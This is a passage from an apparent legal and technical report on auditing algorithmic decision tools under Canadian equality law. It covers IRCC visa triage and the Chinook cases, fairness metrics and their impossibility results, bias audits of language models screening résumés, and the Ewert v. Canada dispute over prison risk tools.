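Federal departments assess such systems with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that rates a system's impact and sets safeguards to match. IRCC's assessment of the visa triage, published in January 2022, rated the impact as moderate, the second of four levels. The safeguards it cited include a review of the rules to check for discriminatory effects and officers' power to overturn an eligibility finding.

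IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes a further check, in which the department redirects a percentage of the files selected for automatic approval to full human review. This can catch people the system should not have approved, but not people it sent to the slower stream when it should have treated them as routine. The second error is more likely to hurt a disadvantaged group.

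The outside review published with the assessment also predates the current directive on automated decisions, which it would now have to satisfy. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, prepared the review in 2018. IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) record that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

### *Haghshenas* and the cases after it

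Applicants have challenged these tools in the Federal Court, mostly without success. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen contested the refusal of a work permit, arguing that the officer had reached the decision with the help of AI through Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision, and held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether AI was used. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the case narrowly, as requiring an applicant to connect the tool to a specific error but not protecting the technology from scrutiny.

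Two months later, Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner from Iran, could not make that connection. In *Raja v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2023) found no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. Raja also complained that his decision took more than eight months when he expected two weeks, but he offered no evidence that the delay was unreasonable or had harmed his case.

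Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook, and the Court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), the same judge observed that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the officer's error.

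The fullest account of Chinook is in *Mehrara v. Canada* (Federal Court, 2024). The applicant had run a production business in Iran and wanted to study management in British Columbia. Justice Battista set aside the refusal because the officer could not see how the program fitted her career, although she had explained it in detail. He did not accept that Chinook had constrained the officer, and he kept the usual presumption that officers have considered all the evidence.

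Mehrara's lawyers did not ask for an order to produce the Chinook material because IRCC deletes it every day and they thought an order would be pointless. Battista held that the Court did not need the material in this case, partly because no risk indicator had been flagged on the file, but warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the Court's approach entitles applicants to know "not much at all" about the technology.

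The applicants in these cases argued that particular refusals were unreasonable or procedurally unfair, so the Court looked at one file and one officer's reasons and did not decide whether the tools comply with section 15. A tool could delay or disadvantage a whole group without leaving a trace in those reasons. The cases show why an individual would struggle to prove such an effect, especially after the department has deleted the records.

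### Can faster approvals deny an equal benefit?

IRCC defends its triage mainly by arguing that the tools only help people. Every refusal comes from an officer, and the department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. On this view, applicants in the slower stream lose nothing, because they get the same individual assessment they would have had without the tools.

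The argument is strong if one looks only at final decisions, but the tool can also make waiting times unequal. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply from each of two groups, and officers eventually approve all of them. Before the tool arrived, everyone waited 45 days. Now applicants in the routine stream wait 5 days and the rest wait 40. The tool puts 60 percent of the first group in the routine stream but only 30 percent of the second, so the average wait falls to 19 days for the first group and 29.5 days for the second. Everyone is better off and approval rates are identical, but the second group now waits an average of 10.5 days longer than the first.

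Section 15 protects equal benefit, and the courts treat equality as comparative, so a general improvement does not rule out a breach. A visa can also lose most of its value if it comes late, as when a student needs to arrive before term starts or a daughter wants to attend a funeral. If a triage system fast-tracks people of a particular national origin less often, it arguably creates a distinction at step one. Step two would depend on how the delay affects them. A few extra days' wait before a holiday would be a weak basis for a claim, while repeated delays that keep families apart could be a serious one.

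Visa applicants face a further difficulty because courts have doubted whether a foreign national outside Canada can rely on section 15. A relative in Canada might have a better chance of bringing the claim. An auditor can measure the gap even if no one has standing to sue over it.

IRCC has published figures for a similar tool, which uses only human-written rules to sort work permit applications from young people under agreements with other countries. IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* describes a test on 21,411 open applications from 2023. The tool placed 6,949 in the stream for automatic eligibility approval and nearly all the rest in a stream for manual review.

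The department considered the results for men and women very similar, because women made up 48 percent of the automatic stream and 54 percent of the manual one. The gap is easier to see in the selection rates, since the tool selected 30 percent of women (3,316 of 11,119) and 35 percent of men (3,633 of 10,288). This modest difference almost disappeared when IRCC ran the tool on applications from 2019 and 2022.

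The differences by citizenship were much larger. The tool placed about half of Japanese applicants in the automatic stream, but none of the 2,195 South Korean or 922 Taiwanese applicants it sorted. Applicants from both places need a medical examination in advance, so an officer has to act on each file. IRCC attributed any disadvantage based on country to the agreements and the department's admissibility rules, "but not to the model itself".

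That is a reasonable answer to a question about software faults, but not to one about equal benefit, since the department wrote or agreed to the rules and built the tool to apply them. There may be good public health grounds for the medical examination, but those belong in the justification. The test also suggests that much of the difference is in waiting time. When IRCC ran the tool on the 2022 applications, the tool assigned 36,501 to manual review, and officers had approved 87 percent of them.

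### What the official rules require

The federal Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making imposes the most direct duties. It requires departments to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the systems it covers. Departments already had to test their data for unintended bias, and amendments in 2023 required them to test the model as well. The amendments also required Gender-Based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for examining how a policy affects people based on gender and other characteristics, such as age, race and disability. The Directive leaves departments to choose the fairness metric and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

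Its coverage also depends on what counts as a decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision about a client. On that basis, the department lists no assessment as required for the tool that assigns study permit applications to officers. An assessment is in progress for a spreadsheet aid whose description matches Chinook. The rule makes sense if the concern is software replacing officials, but it can leave out tools that affect which applicants wait.

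The Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Law Commission of Ontario released a voluntary human rights impact assessment for AI in 2024. It is the Canadian instrument closest to the legal test, because it helps organizations check whether a system treats people differently on protected grounds and whether the law permits the difference. Groups that assess AI systems have told the Commission that organizations often overlook discrimination because they lack the expertise to look for it. The assessment is meant to address this problem.

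CAN-ASC-6.2, a standard from the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada, covers accessible and equitable AI for people with disabilities. It concentrates on one protected ground and, like other federal accessibility standards, is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations.

Since January 1, 2026, Ontario has required private-sector employers to disclose in public job postings that they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The rule does not require them to test for bias. Nova Scotia's Bill 234, introduced in 2026, would also require employers to disclose the AI's purpose and what applicant information they give it. Disclosure could help a rejected applicant support a *Moore* claim, but an employer's use of AI does not by itself show that a protected characteristic was a factor in the rejection.

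The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have set a broader rule, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It would have required companies to identify and reduce the risk of "biased output", defined as unjustified adverse differentiation on the grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act. Scassa (2024), in *A Reasonable Apprehension of AI Bias*, objected that this would draw attention to the machine's output and away from the people and institutions around it. She also noted that a system can be unfair to rural residents, for example, without discriminating on any protected ground.

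No instrument in force requires an organization to work through the section 15 test. Government bodies must still obey the Charter, but a department could complete its impact assessment, compare a few rates and publish the results without considering whether a remaining gap deepens a group's disadvantage or who was discouraged from applying. An auditor who wants a substantive equality analysis has to add it to the official forms.

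### Group data that agencies do not hold

Even a willing auditor may lack the data. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, the department protects privacy by limiting its AI and automation tools to information it already collects and needs to process applications. The published test of the youth work permit tool accordingly covers gender, age and citizenship, but has no results for race, religion or disability.

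Citizenship is a poor substitute for ethnic origin. IRCC counted 6,403 applicants from France as a single group, so the test could not show whether the tool treated French citizens of North African descent differently from others. Small groups also make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Only four applicants in the test had a gender recorded as other than male or female, and the department left most countries out of its citizenship table because they had too few applications.

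An agency can ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, but some will refuse, perhaps because they fear the answer will affect their case. It can instead estimate race from names or postal codes, but this produces errors that may differ between groups. It is safer to collect the information separately and keep it from the officers who decide. Ontario's Anti-Racism Act of 2017 provides for public bodies to collect race-based data in fields such as child welfare, education and justice, so there is no general legal ban on collecting it.

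The legal inquiry can continue when statistics are missing. According to the Department of Justice Canada, claimants may show that a rule affects a group in a qualitatively different way, and courts do not insist on data that is not generally available. An auditor of the visa triage could start with the ten-year rule, find out which nationalities officers refused most often over that period, and interview applicants about how the longer wait affected them.

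## Computing the fairness metrics and reading the results

Suppose the agency that looks for overpayments wants to know whether its model treats single and married recipients fairly. Marital status is an analogous ground under section 15, so a gap between the two groups could matter in law. Staff check 1,000 files from each group by hand and compare what they find with the model's flags. The earlier table gives the figures for married recipients.

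| | Single recipients | Married recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment recorded, flagged (true positives) | 300 | 150 |
| Overpayment recorded, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 50 |
| No overpayment recorded, flagged (false positives) | 200 | 100 |
| No overpayment recorded, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 700 |

The base rates are 40 percent for single recipients and 20 percent for married ones. The metrics come out as follows.

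| Metric | Single | Married | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (share flagged) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 250/1,000 = 25% | Fails |
| Equalized odds: true positive rate | 300/400 = 75% | 150/200 = 75% | Equal |
| Equalized odds: false positive rate | 200/600 = 33.3% | 100/800 = 12.5% | Unequal, so equalized odds fails |
| Predictive parity (precision) | 300/500 = 60% | 150/250 = 60% | Passes |

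The agency can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable for single and married recipients and that the model finds the same share of overpayments in each group. But among recipients with clean files, the model is 2.7 times as likely to flag a single person as a married one.

The table isn't enough to test calibration, which depends on the scores behind the flags. If the model's only output were flag or no flag, calibration would fail, because 20 percent of unflagged single recipients had an overpayment (100 of 500), compared with 6.7 percent of unflagged married recipients (50 of 750). The table also isn't enough to test individual fairness, which requires a measure of similarity, or unawareness, which requires the list of variables.

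### Why the false positive rates differ

The gap follows from the other figures. In a group of N people with base rate p, the model's true positives number

true positives = true positive rate × p × N

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so the false positives are

false positives = true positives × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who have no recorded overpayment gives the false positive rate:

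false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

For single recipients this is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75 = 33.3 percent, and for married recipients it is (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75 = 12.5 percent. Only the base rate term differs, so the gap can appear without a programming error or anyone targeting single people.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show how unequal error rates lead to unequal penalties. Among people without the outcome, the difference in average penalty between groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty for being flagged. If a flag suspends payments for 30 days, single recipients with clean files lose an average of 10 days of support, and married ones lose 3.75.

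Each way the agency could try to close the gap has a drawback. If it keeps precision at 60 percent and lowers the false positive rate for single recipients to 12.5 percent, their true positive rate must fall to about 28 percent, so the model would miss most of their overpayments. It could instead make the model worse for married recipients, flagging 267 of their clean files instead of 100, which would equalize the error rates without helping anyone. The best remedy would be better information about single recipients. If the model flagged only 75 of their clean files while still finding 300 overpayments, the error rates would match, but precision would be 80 percent for single recipients and 60 percent for married ones. Predictive parity would then fail, even though fewer single recipients would be wrongly flagged.

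### The impossibility results

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in school and job testing proposed competing definitions of a fair test and found that no test could satisfy them all at once. The conflict returned in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

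Both were right. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found roughly equal precision but very unequal error rates. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. When base rates differ, the equation shows that a tool with equal precision cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. A narrow exception is a tool whose flags are all correct, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups whatever the base rates.

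Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in each group, and people without the outcome do too. Scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so an agency can't avoid the problem by going back to caseworkers.

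Demographic parity conflicts with the other metrics too. The share of a group that a model flags equals p × true positive rate / precision, so a model with equal true positive rates and equal precision flags groups in proportion to their base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, a score can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it carries no information about the outcome. If the agency tossed a coin for each file, it would satisfy both metrics by flagging about half the files in each group, both with and without overpayments, but the flags would be right 40 percent of the time for single recipients and 20 percent for married ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on résumé screening, raises the possibility that some tools appear unbiased in real audits only because they don't work.

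### What later work has added

Few auditors would insist that rates match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations that satisfy all three limits when base rates differ by less than about 20 points. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also has an approximate version, but this finding is compatible with it because five points is a fairly generous tolerance.

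Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that would meet the limits. In Taiwanese loan data, where men's and women's base rates of default differed by 3.3 percentage points, they found one at every selection size they tried. In Ukrainian data on a German exam, where rural and urban students' base rates differed by 18.4 percentage points, they found none. The search used the recorded outcomes, so a model that has to predict them may not be able to find a suitable selection even where one exists.

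A model can pass easily by flagging very few people. Suppose the agency raises its threshold until the model flags only 100 single and 50 married recipients, and precision stays at 60 percent for both groups. The true positive rate is then 15 percent in both groups, and the false positive rates are 6.7 percent for single recipients and 2.5 percent for married ones. All the gaps are under five points, so the model passes, even though it misses 85 percent of overpayments and a single recipient with a clean file is still 2.7 times as likely as a married one to be wrongly flagged. An auditor should report the ratio between groups as well as the difference.

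Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question whether base rates have to be fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to how an institution classifies them, the institution can adjust the rewards and penalties until both groups behave alike, which makes equal error rates compatible with equal precision. But the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups. Our agency might have to punish a single recipient more heavily than a married one for the same overpayment, which would itself be a distinction based on marital status. The approach also assumes that people control the outcome, but many overpayments are the agency's own mistakes.

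Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of fairness criteria will violate some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. Their definition of a criterion is broad enough to include comparisons that nobody would care about, so the theorem doesn't show that every model is unfair in a sense that matters. But it does show that passing every criterion on a list, however long, doesn't prove a model is fair.

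### When staff watch one group more closely

So far the calculations have treated the recorded overpayments as the truth. Suppose staff visit single recipients at home to look for undeclared partners, but do not visit married recipients. Staff found 100 of the 400 overpayments recorded for single recipients only because of these visits, and the model flagged 75 of those 100 people. If the auditor counts only the overpayments staff would have recorded without the visits, the single recipients' figures change as follows.

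| Single recipients | As reported | By the standard applied to married recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 400/1,000 = 40% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 225/500 = 45% |
| True positive rate | 300/400 = 75% | 225/300 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33.3% | 275/700 = 39.3% |

The agency's report still gives precision of 60 percent for both groups. Measured against a comparable standard, precision is 45 percent for single recipients and 60 percent for married ones, so the model fails the only group metric it had clearly passed.

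The 100 overpayments may be real, but visits to married recipients would probably have found some as well, and some of the flags now counted as mistakes would then have been correct. That would raise precision for married recipients rather than lower it for single recipients. Either correction opens a gap, but the auditor can't know its true size without checking both groups in the same way. Rechecking a random sample of files from each group, using one method and staff who cannot see the flags, would be a good start.

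Criminal justice data have this problem on a large scale. Chouldechova warned that the COMPAS data record who was caught. American police had recently solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, fairness tests may mislead. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

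A label can also understate a group's needs. *The Fairness Field Guide* describes an American health tool that used patients' predicted medical costs to decide who was sick enough for extra care. Black patients faced more barriers to treatment, so their care tended to cost less. They made up 17.7 percent of the patients selected, and researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5 percent without the bias.

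Researchers can measure the damage exactly when they corrupt good labels on purpose. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such an experiment with software that outlines objects in pictures. In one dataset, heavier corruption widened the true gap between groups from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The measured gap shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so an auditor who saw only that gap would have thought the software was becoming fairer.

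Unequal base rates cause the impossibility, so a developer might try to even them out in the data. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this with data on age discrimination in hiring. The resulting models looked unbiased by the usual metrics, but when the researchers corrected the test labels, they still found a disparity of 10 percentage points.

### Small groups

Even with good labels, a gap may be due to chance. For two rates r₁ and r₂ with denominators n₁ and n₂, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is

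(r₁ − r₂) ± 1.96 × √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂]

Each rate's denominator includes only the recipients that rate covers. For false positive rates, these are the 600 single and 800 married recipients with clean files. With groups of this size, the 20.8-point gap has an uncertainty interval of about 16 to 25 points, so it is hard to attribute to chance.

If staff had checked only 30 single recipients' files and found the same proportions, 18 would have been clean and the model would have flagged six of those. The gap would still be 20.8 points, but the interval would run from about −1 to 43. The agency could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", and readers might think the model had passed, even though the data would also be compatible with a gap twice as large as the one observed.

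Small samples are a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. In an American experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers called back 9.65 percent of résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) gives an interval of 1.7 to 4.7 points for this 3.2-point gap, based on 4,870 résumés. With a tenth as many résumés, the same rates would give an interval of about −1.6 to 8.0 points.

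Combining protected grounds, such as age and sex, makes groups smaller still, but leaving out these combinations can hide disparities. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cites an audit of a public employment service in which overall parity between men and women could mask differences by age, salary level and combinations of characteristics. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms, about one in 20 comparisons at the usual significance threshold when no real differences exist. An auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for their number.

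### The four-fifths rule

Auditors often borrow the four-fifths rule from American employment discrimination law. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the rule treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It is a relaxed form of demographic parity. The rule is not a legal threshold in Canada, so neither passing nor failing it settles whether a system discriminates under Canadian law.

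In the overpayment example, recipients get the favourable result when the model does not flag them. This happens to 50 percent of single recipients and 75 percent of married ones, so the ratio is 0.67 and the model fails. The version that flags only 100 single and 50 married recipients has a ratio of 90/95, or 0.95, and passes, even though it still flags single recipients twice as often as married ones. When adverse decisions are rare, nearly everyone gets the favourable result, so the rule can hardly ever detect a disparity. The rule also does not account for sample size.

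### Audits of language models that screen applicants

Employers can ask a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched four pairs of invented candidates to each of 6,006 real American job postings. The candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged all 24,024 pairs, one candidate at a time, answering yes or no to offering a phone interview.

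The main metric was the difference in callback rates, which is a demographic parity gap. Nobody hired these candidates, so there were no outcome labels for computing equalized odds or predictive parity.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points (interval 1.82 to 2.43). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues also compared men and women on 13 models, and ten favoured women.

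GPT-3.5-turbo would pass the four-fifths rule easily. It selected about 91 percent of candidates, so its gap between the sexes gives a ratio of about 0.98. Only Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points, is near the 0.8 threshold. Its callback rate was about 25 percent, and if that is the average for both sexes, the ratio is roughly 0.79.

The results also contain a disparity that the callback gap does not show. GPT-oss-120b favoured Black names by only 0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But it gave the two candidates in a pair different answers 2,803 times, or in about 12 percent of pairs. The gap is small only because 1,382 of these answers favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black one. The model comes very close to demographic parity but violates individual fairness by giving different answers to people with identical qualifications. Some of these differences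 may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same request even on settings meant to prevent it.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. After correction, none of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points.

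The researchers also checked whether their audit could have detected a disparity, a step many auditors neglect. They planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and recovered the large ones well, but could not reliably detect the smallest. They then tested whether they could rule out a remaining gap as large as one reported in earlier research. For rankings, they could rule it out in hiring but not in lending or triage, where the results were too imprecise. Listing a candidate first improved that candidate's ranking by 0.11 positions, about as much as the largest demographic difference in the audit.

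An audit's result can depend on which output it measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the apparent sex and ethnic group, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. One of the models was GPT-4o-mini, which had favoured women for callbacks in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The two designs aren't fully comparable, because Keita and colleagues also described men and women differently, with words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When they used identical descriptions on 300 résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models.

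Canadian employers should be careful about relying on any of these results, because the names and postings are largely American and a model may miss the cue it is meant to react to. In a check by Keita and colleagues, models recognized the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time, so a finding of no gap for that group would mean little. Removing names isn't a safe alternative, since *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that language models can infer an applicant's background from other résumé details.

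### Alike in what respect?

The error metrics are all versions of the "similarly situated" test. Under equalized odds, people count as alike if they have the same recorded outcome, under predictive parity if the model flagged them, and under calibration if they have the same score. ProPublica and Northpointe both wanted like defendants treated alike, but ProPublica compared people who had not reoffended, while Northpointe compared people whom the tool had labelled high risk. A tool generally can't satisfy both when base rates differ, but this mathematical limit is no reason to prefer either comparison. Justice McIntyre's objection in *Andrews* applies here because someone has to choose what makes people alike, and that choice can decide the result.

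Passing one of these metrics therefore establishes formal equality in one respect, for the data and type of decision tested. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) calls this method "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a single decision point without its context. In the overpayment example, predictive parity means that a flag is equally good evidence of a recorded overpayment for single and married recipients. This helps an investigator decide which files to open, but it does not answer a single recipient's objection that the records come from home visits that married people never receive.

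Demographic parity fits this account less well because it compares results without first establishing who is alike. In the résumé audits, though, the applicants were identical by design, so a gap in callbacks also breaches formal equality. Gao and colleagues therefore object to a preference for Black names as much as to one for white names. Step two of the section 15 test is not symmetrical, because it depends on whether the group that loses out is already disadvantaged.

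A failed test shows that people alike in the chosen respect fared differently, but not why. The agency could explain its unequal false positive rates by saying that any model with the same precision and true positive rate would produce them at these base rates. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't resolve the complaint under substantive equality, because single recipients with clean files still face more unwarranted investigations.

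## Checking whether a tool works equally well for each group: prison risk assessment in Canada

Psychologists call a tool valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. An auditor who has computed a tool's fairness metrics may still not know whether it is valid. A tool can be valid for one group and not for another, perhaps because its developers tested it on only one of them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, first complained about this problem to Canada's prison service in 2000, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard the dispute in 2017.

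### *Ewert* and the five tools

The Correctional Service of Canada runs the federal prisons, which hold people serving sentences of two years or more. Ewert is serving two concurrent life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned five tools that he challenged:

- The Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised measures psychopathy, and assessors also use it to estimate the risk of reoffending.
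- The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide estimate the risk of violent reoffending.
- The Static-99 estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending.
- The Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender rates the risk of sexual reoffending, and staff use it in connection with treatment.

Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested these tools on mostly non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous people. The trial judge found that the service had considered scores from some of the tools when it set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

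Stephen Hart, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, testified for Ewert that the tools probably worked at least somewhat differently for Indigenous people because of cultural differences. He could not say whether the bias was slight and tolerable or profound. Researchers have methods for finding out, but nobody had completed such an analysis for these tools. A 2013 study suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicts reoffending by Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. Marnie Rice, the government's expert, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. The trial judge generally accepted Hart's evidence and gave Rice's little weight.

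The service had known about the concern since 2000. It told Ewert that it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance because it was reviewing its tools, and the federal courts dismissed his challenge as premature, partly because of that review. By the trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review.

### Why the accuracy duty succeeded

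Ewert won under an ordinary statute, the Corrections and Conditional Release Act. Section 24(1) requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against him because he had not proved that the tools gave false results, or were likely to. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven to two, that he did not have to prove this. Justice Wagner wrote that the issue was whether the service had taken reasonable steps, not whether its information was wrong. The service had tested other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it knew what reasonable steps it could take. It had done no research on these five tools, although such research would have been feasible, if difficult.

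The government argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that an actuarial score cannot be "accurate", since it can only predict poorly, moderately well or strongly. Wagner replied that the service must then take steps to rely on scores that predict strongly. The government also defended the tools as an objective check on clinicians' biases. Wagner thought this made it more important to verify them.

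Wagner used substantive equality to interpret the statute. Section 4(g) of the same Act says that correctional practices must respect cultural differences and respond to the special needs of Indigenous people, among others. Wagner read this as an instruction from Parliament to pursue substantive equality in correctional outcomes. He wrote that officials must stop assuming that "all offenders can be treated fairly by being treated the same way".

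Justice Rowe, joined by Justice Côté, dissented on the accuracy duty. He thought section 24(1) dealt with facts such as a date of birth or a criminal record, so the service would breach it by recording the 89th percentile for a prisoner who scored in the 98th, but not by using a test of doubtful validity. In his view, prisoners could challenge the test through a grievance and judicial review. He also asked how valid a tool must be to count as accurate, and whether the service must study Métis prisoners separately from other Indigenous prisoners, women from men, or people living on reserve from those living off it. The majority left these questions open, and an auditor has to answer them before choosing a sample.

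### Why the section 15 claim failed

Ewert also argued that the service used reliable information about non-Indigenous prisoners and unreliable information about Indigenous ones, which led it to treat Indigenous prisoners more harshly. All nine judges rejected this claim. The evidence established a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk or that anyone had served time in harsher conditions as a result. An inaccurate tool could also underestimate risk, which Wagner counted as a danger to the public.

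His claim under section 7 of the Charter, which protects liberty and security of the person, failed for a similar reason. Doubt about how well the tools worked was not enough to prove that using them had no rational connection to predicting risk.

So the missing research helped Ewert's claim under the statute but hurt his claim under the Charter. This is a weakness in section 15 as a template for audits. The service, unlike prisoners, held the records needed for a validation study, so an institution that never checks its tools can make an equality claim against it harder to prove. (The Court returned to the claimant's burden of proof in *R. v. Sharma*, which also concerned Indigenous offenders.) An audit should therefore be able to report a lack of validation for a group as a failing, without first showing which way the tool errs.

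Whether that failing is also unlawful depends on the institution. Section 24(1) binds only the prison service. The federal Privacy Act puts a similarly worded duty on government institutions that use personal information to make decisions about people, but the Supreme Court of Canada did not decide in *Ewert* whether that duty extends to the validity of a tool. The Court declared that the prison service had breached its duty, but this did not overturn any decision about Ewert. To keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. It might then have to modify or abandon them.

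### Ranking, calibration and single items

Validation studies usually begin with how well a tool separates people who go on to have the outcome from people who don't. Statisticians call this "discrimination", which has nothing to do with the legal meaning. The standard measure is the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ × P(S₁ = S₀)

S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen person who had the outcome, and S₀ is the score of a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 means the tool does no better than chance, and 1.0 means everyone with the outcome scored higher than everyone without it. An auditor computes the AUC separately for each group.

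Equal AUCs don't rule out the kind of overestimate that Ewert feared. Suppose a tool gave every Indigenous prisoner ten extra points for no good reason. Their scores would stay in the same order relative to one another, so their AUC would not change, but some of them would cross the threshold into a higher security level.

Calibration can show whether the ten extra points are undeserved, if staff record outcomes in the same way for both groups. If the points are undeserved, Indigenous prisoners will have the outcome less often than other prisoners with the same score.

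Neither test shows which part of a tool is at fault, so an auditor should also check the individual items. An item measures the same thing in two groups if

P(X = x | θ, A = a) = P(X = x | θ, A = b), for every x and θ

X is the answer to the item and θ is the underlying quality the tool is meant to measure, such as a tendency to violence. People with the same θ should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Nobody can observe θ directly, so analysts usually substitute the person's score on the rest of the tool.

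In an invented example about employment history, 60 percent of previously unemployed prisoners from a city with plenty of jobs are later involved in violence, compared with 30 percent of those who had worked. Among prisoners from remote communities with hardly any jobs, the figures are 46 and 44 percent. If the tool adds ten points for unemployment, those points help predict violence in the first group but barely do so in the second, where they mostly reflect where someone lived. The tool could still have a respectable AUC for both groups if its other items were better predictors.

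A criminal record can have the same defect. Holmes Skinner (2018), in *Ewert v Canada*, writes that racial profiling exposes Indigenous people to more police scrutiny, which leads to charges, and that discrimination then leads to harsher sentences. If she is right, the same number of convictions may not indicate the same behaviour in an Indigenous prisoner as in a white one.

### How the Custody Rating Scale sorts prisoners

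The prison service has published far more about a sixth tool, the Custody Rating Scale, which was not at issue in *Ewert*. It helps staff decide whether a new prisoner goes to minimum, medium or maximum security. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) lists the scale's 12 items, which form two subscales.

| Subscale | Items | Minimum | Maximum |
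|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional adjustment | Previous prison incidents; escape history; street stability; alcohol and drug use; age at sentencing | 0 to 85 | 95 or more |
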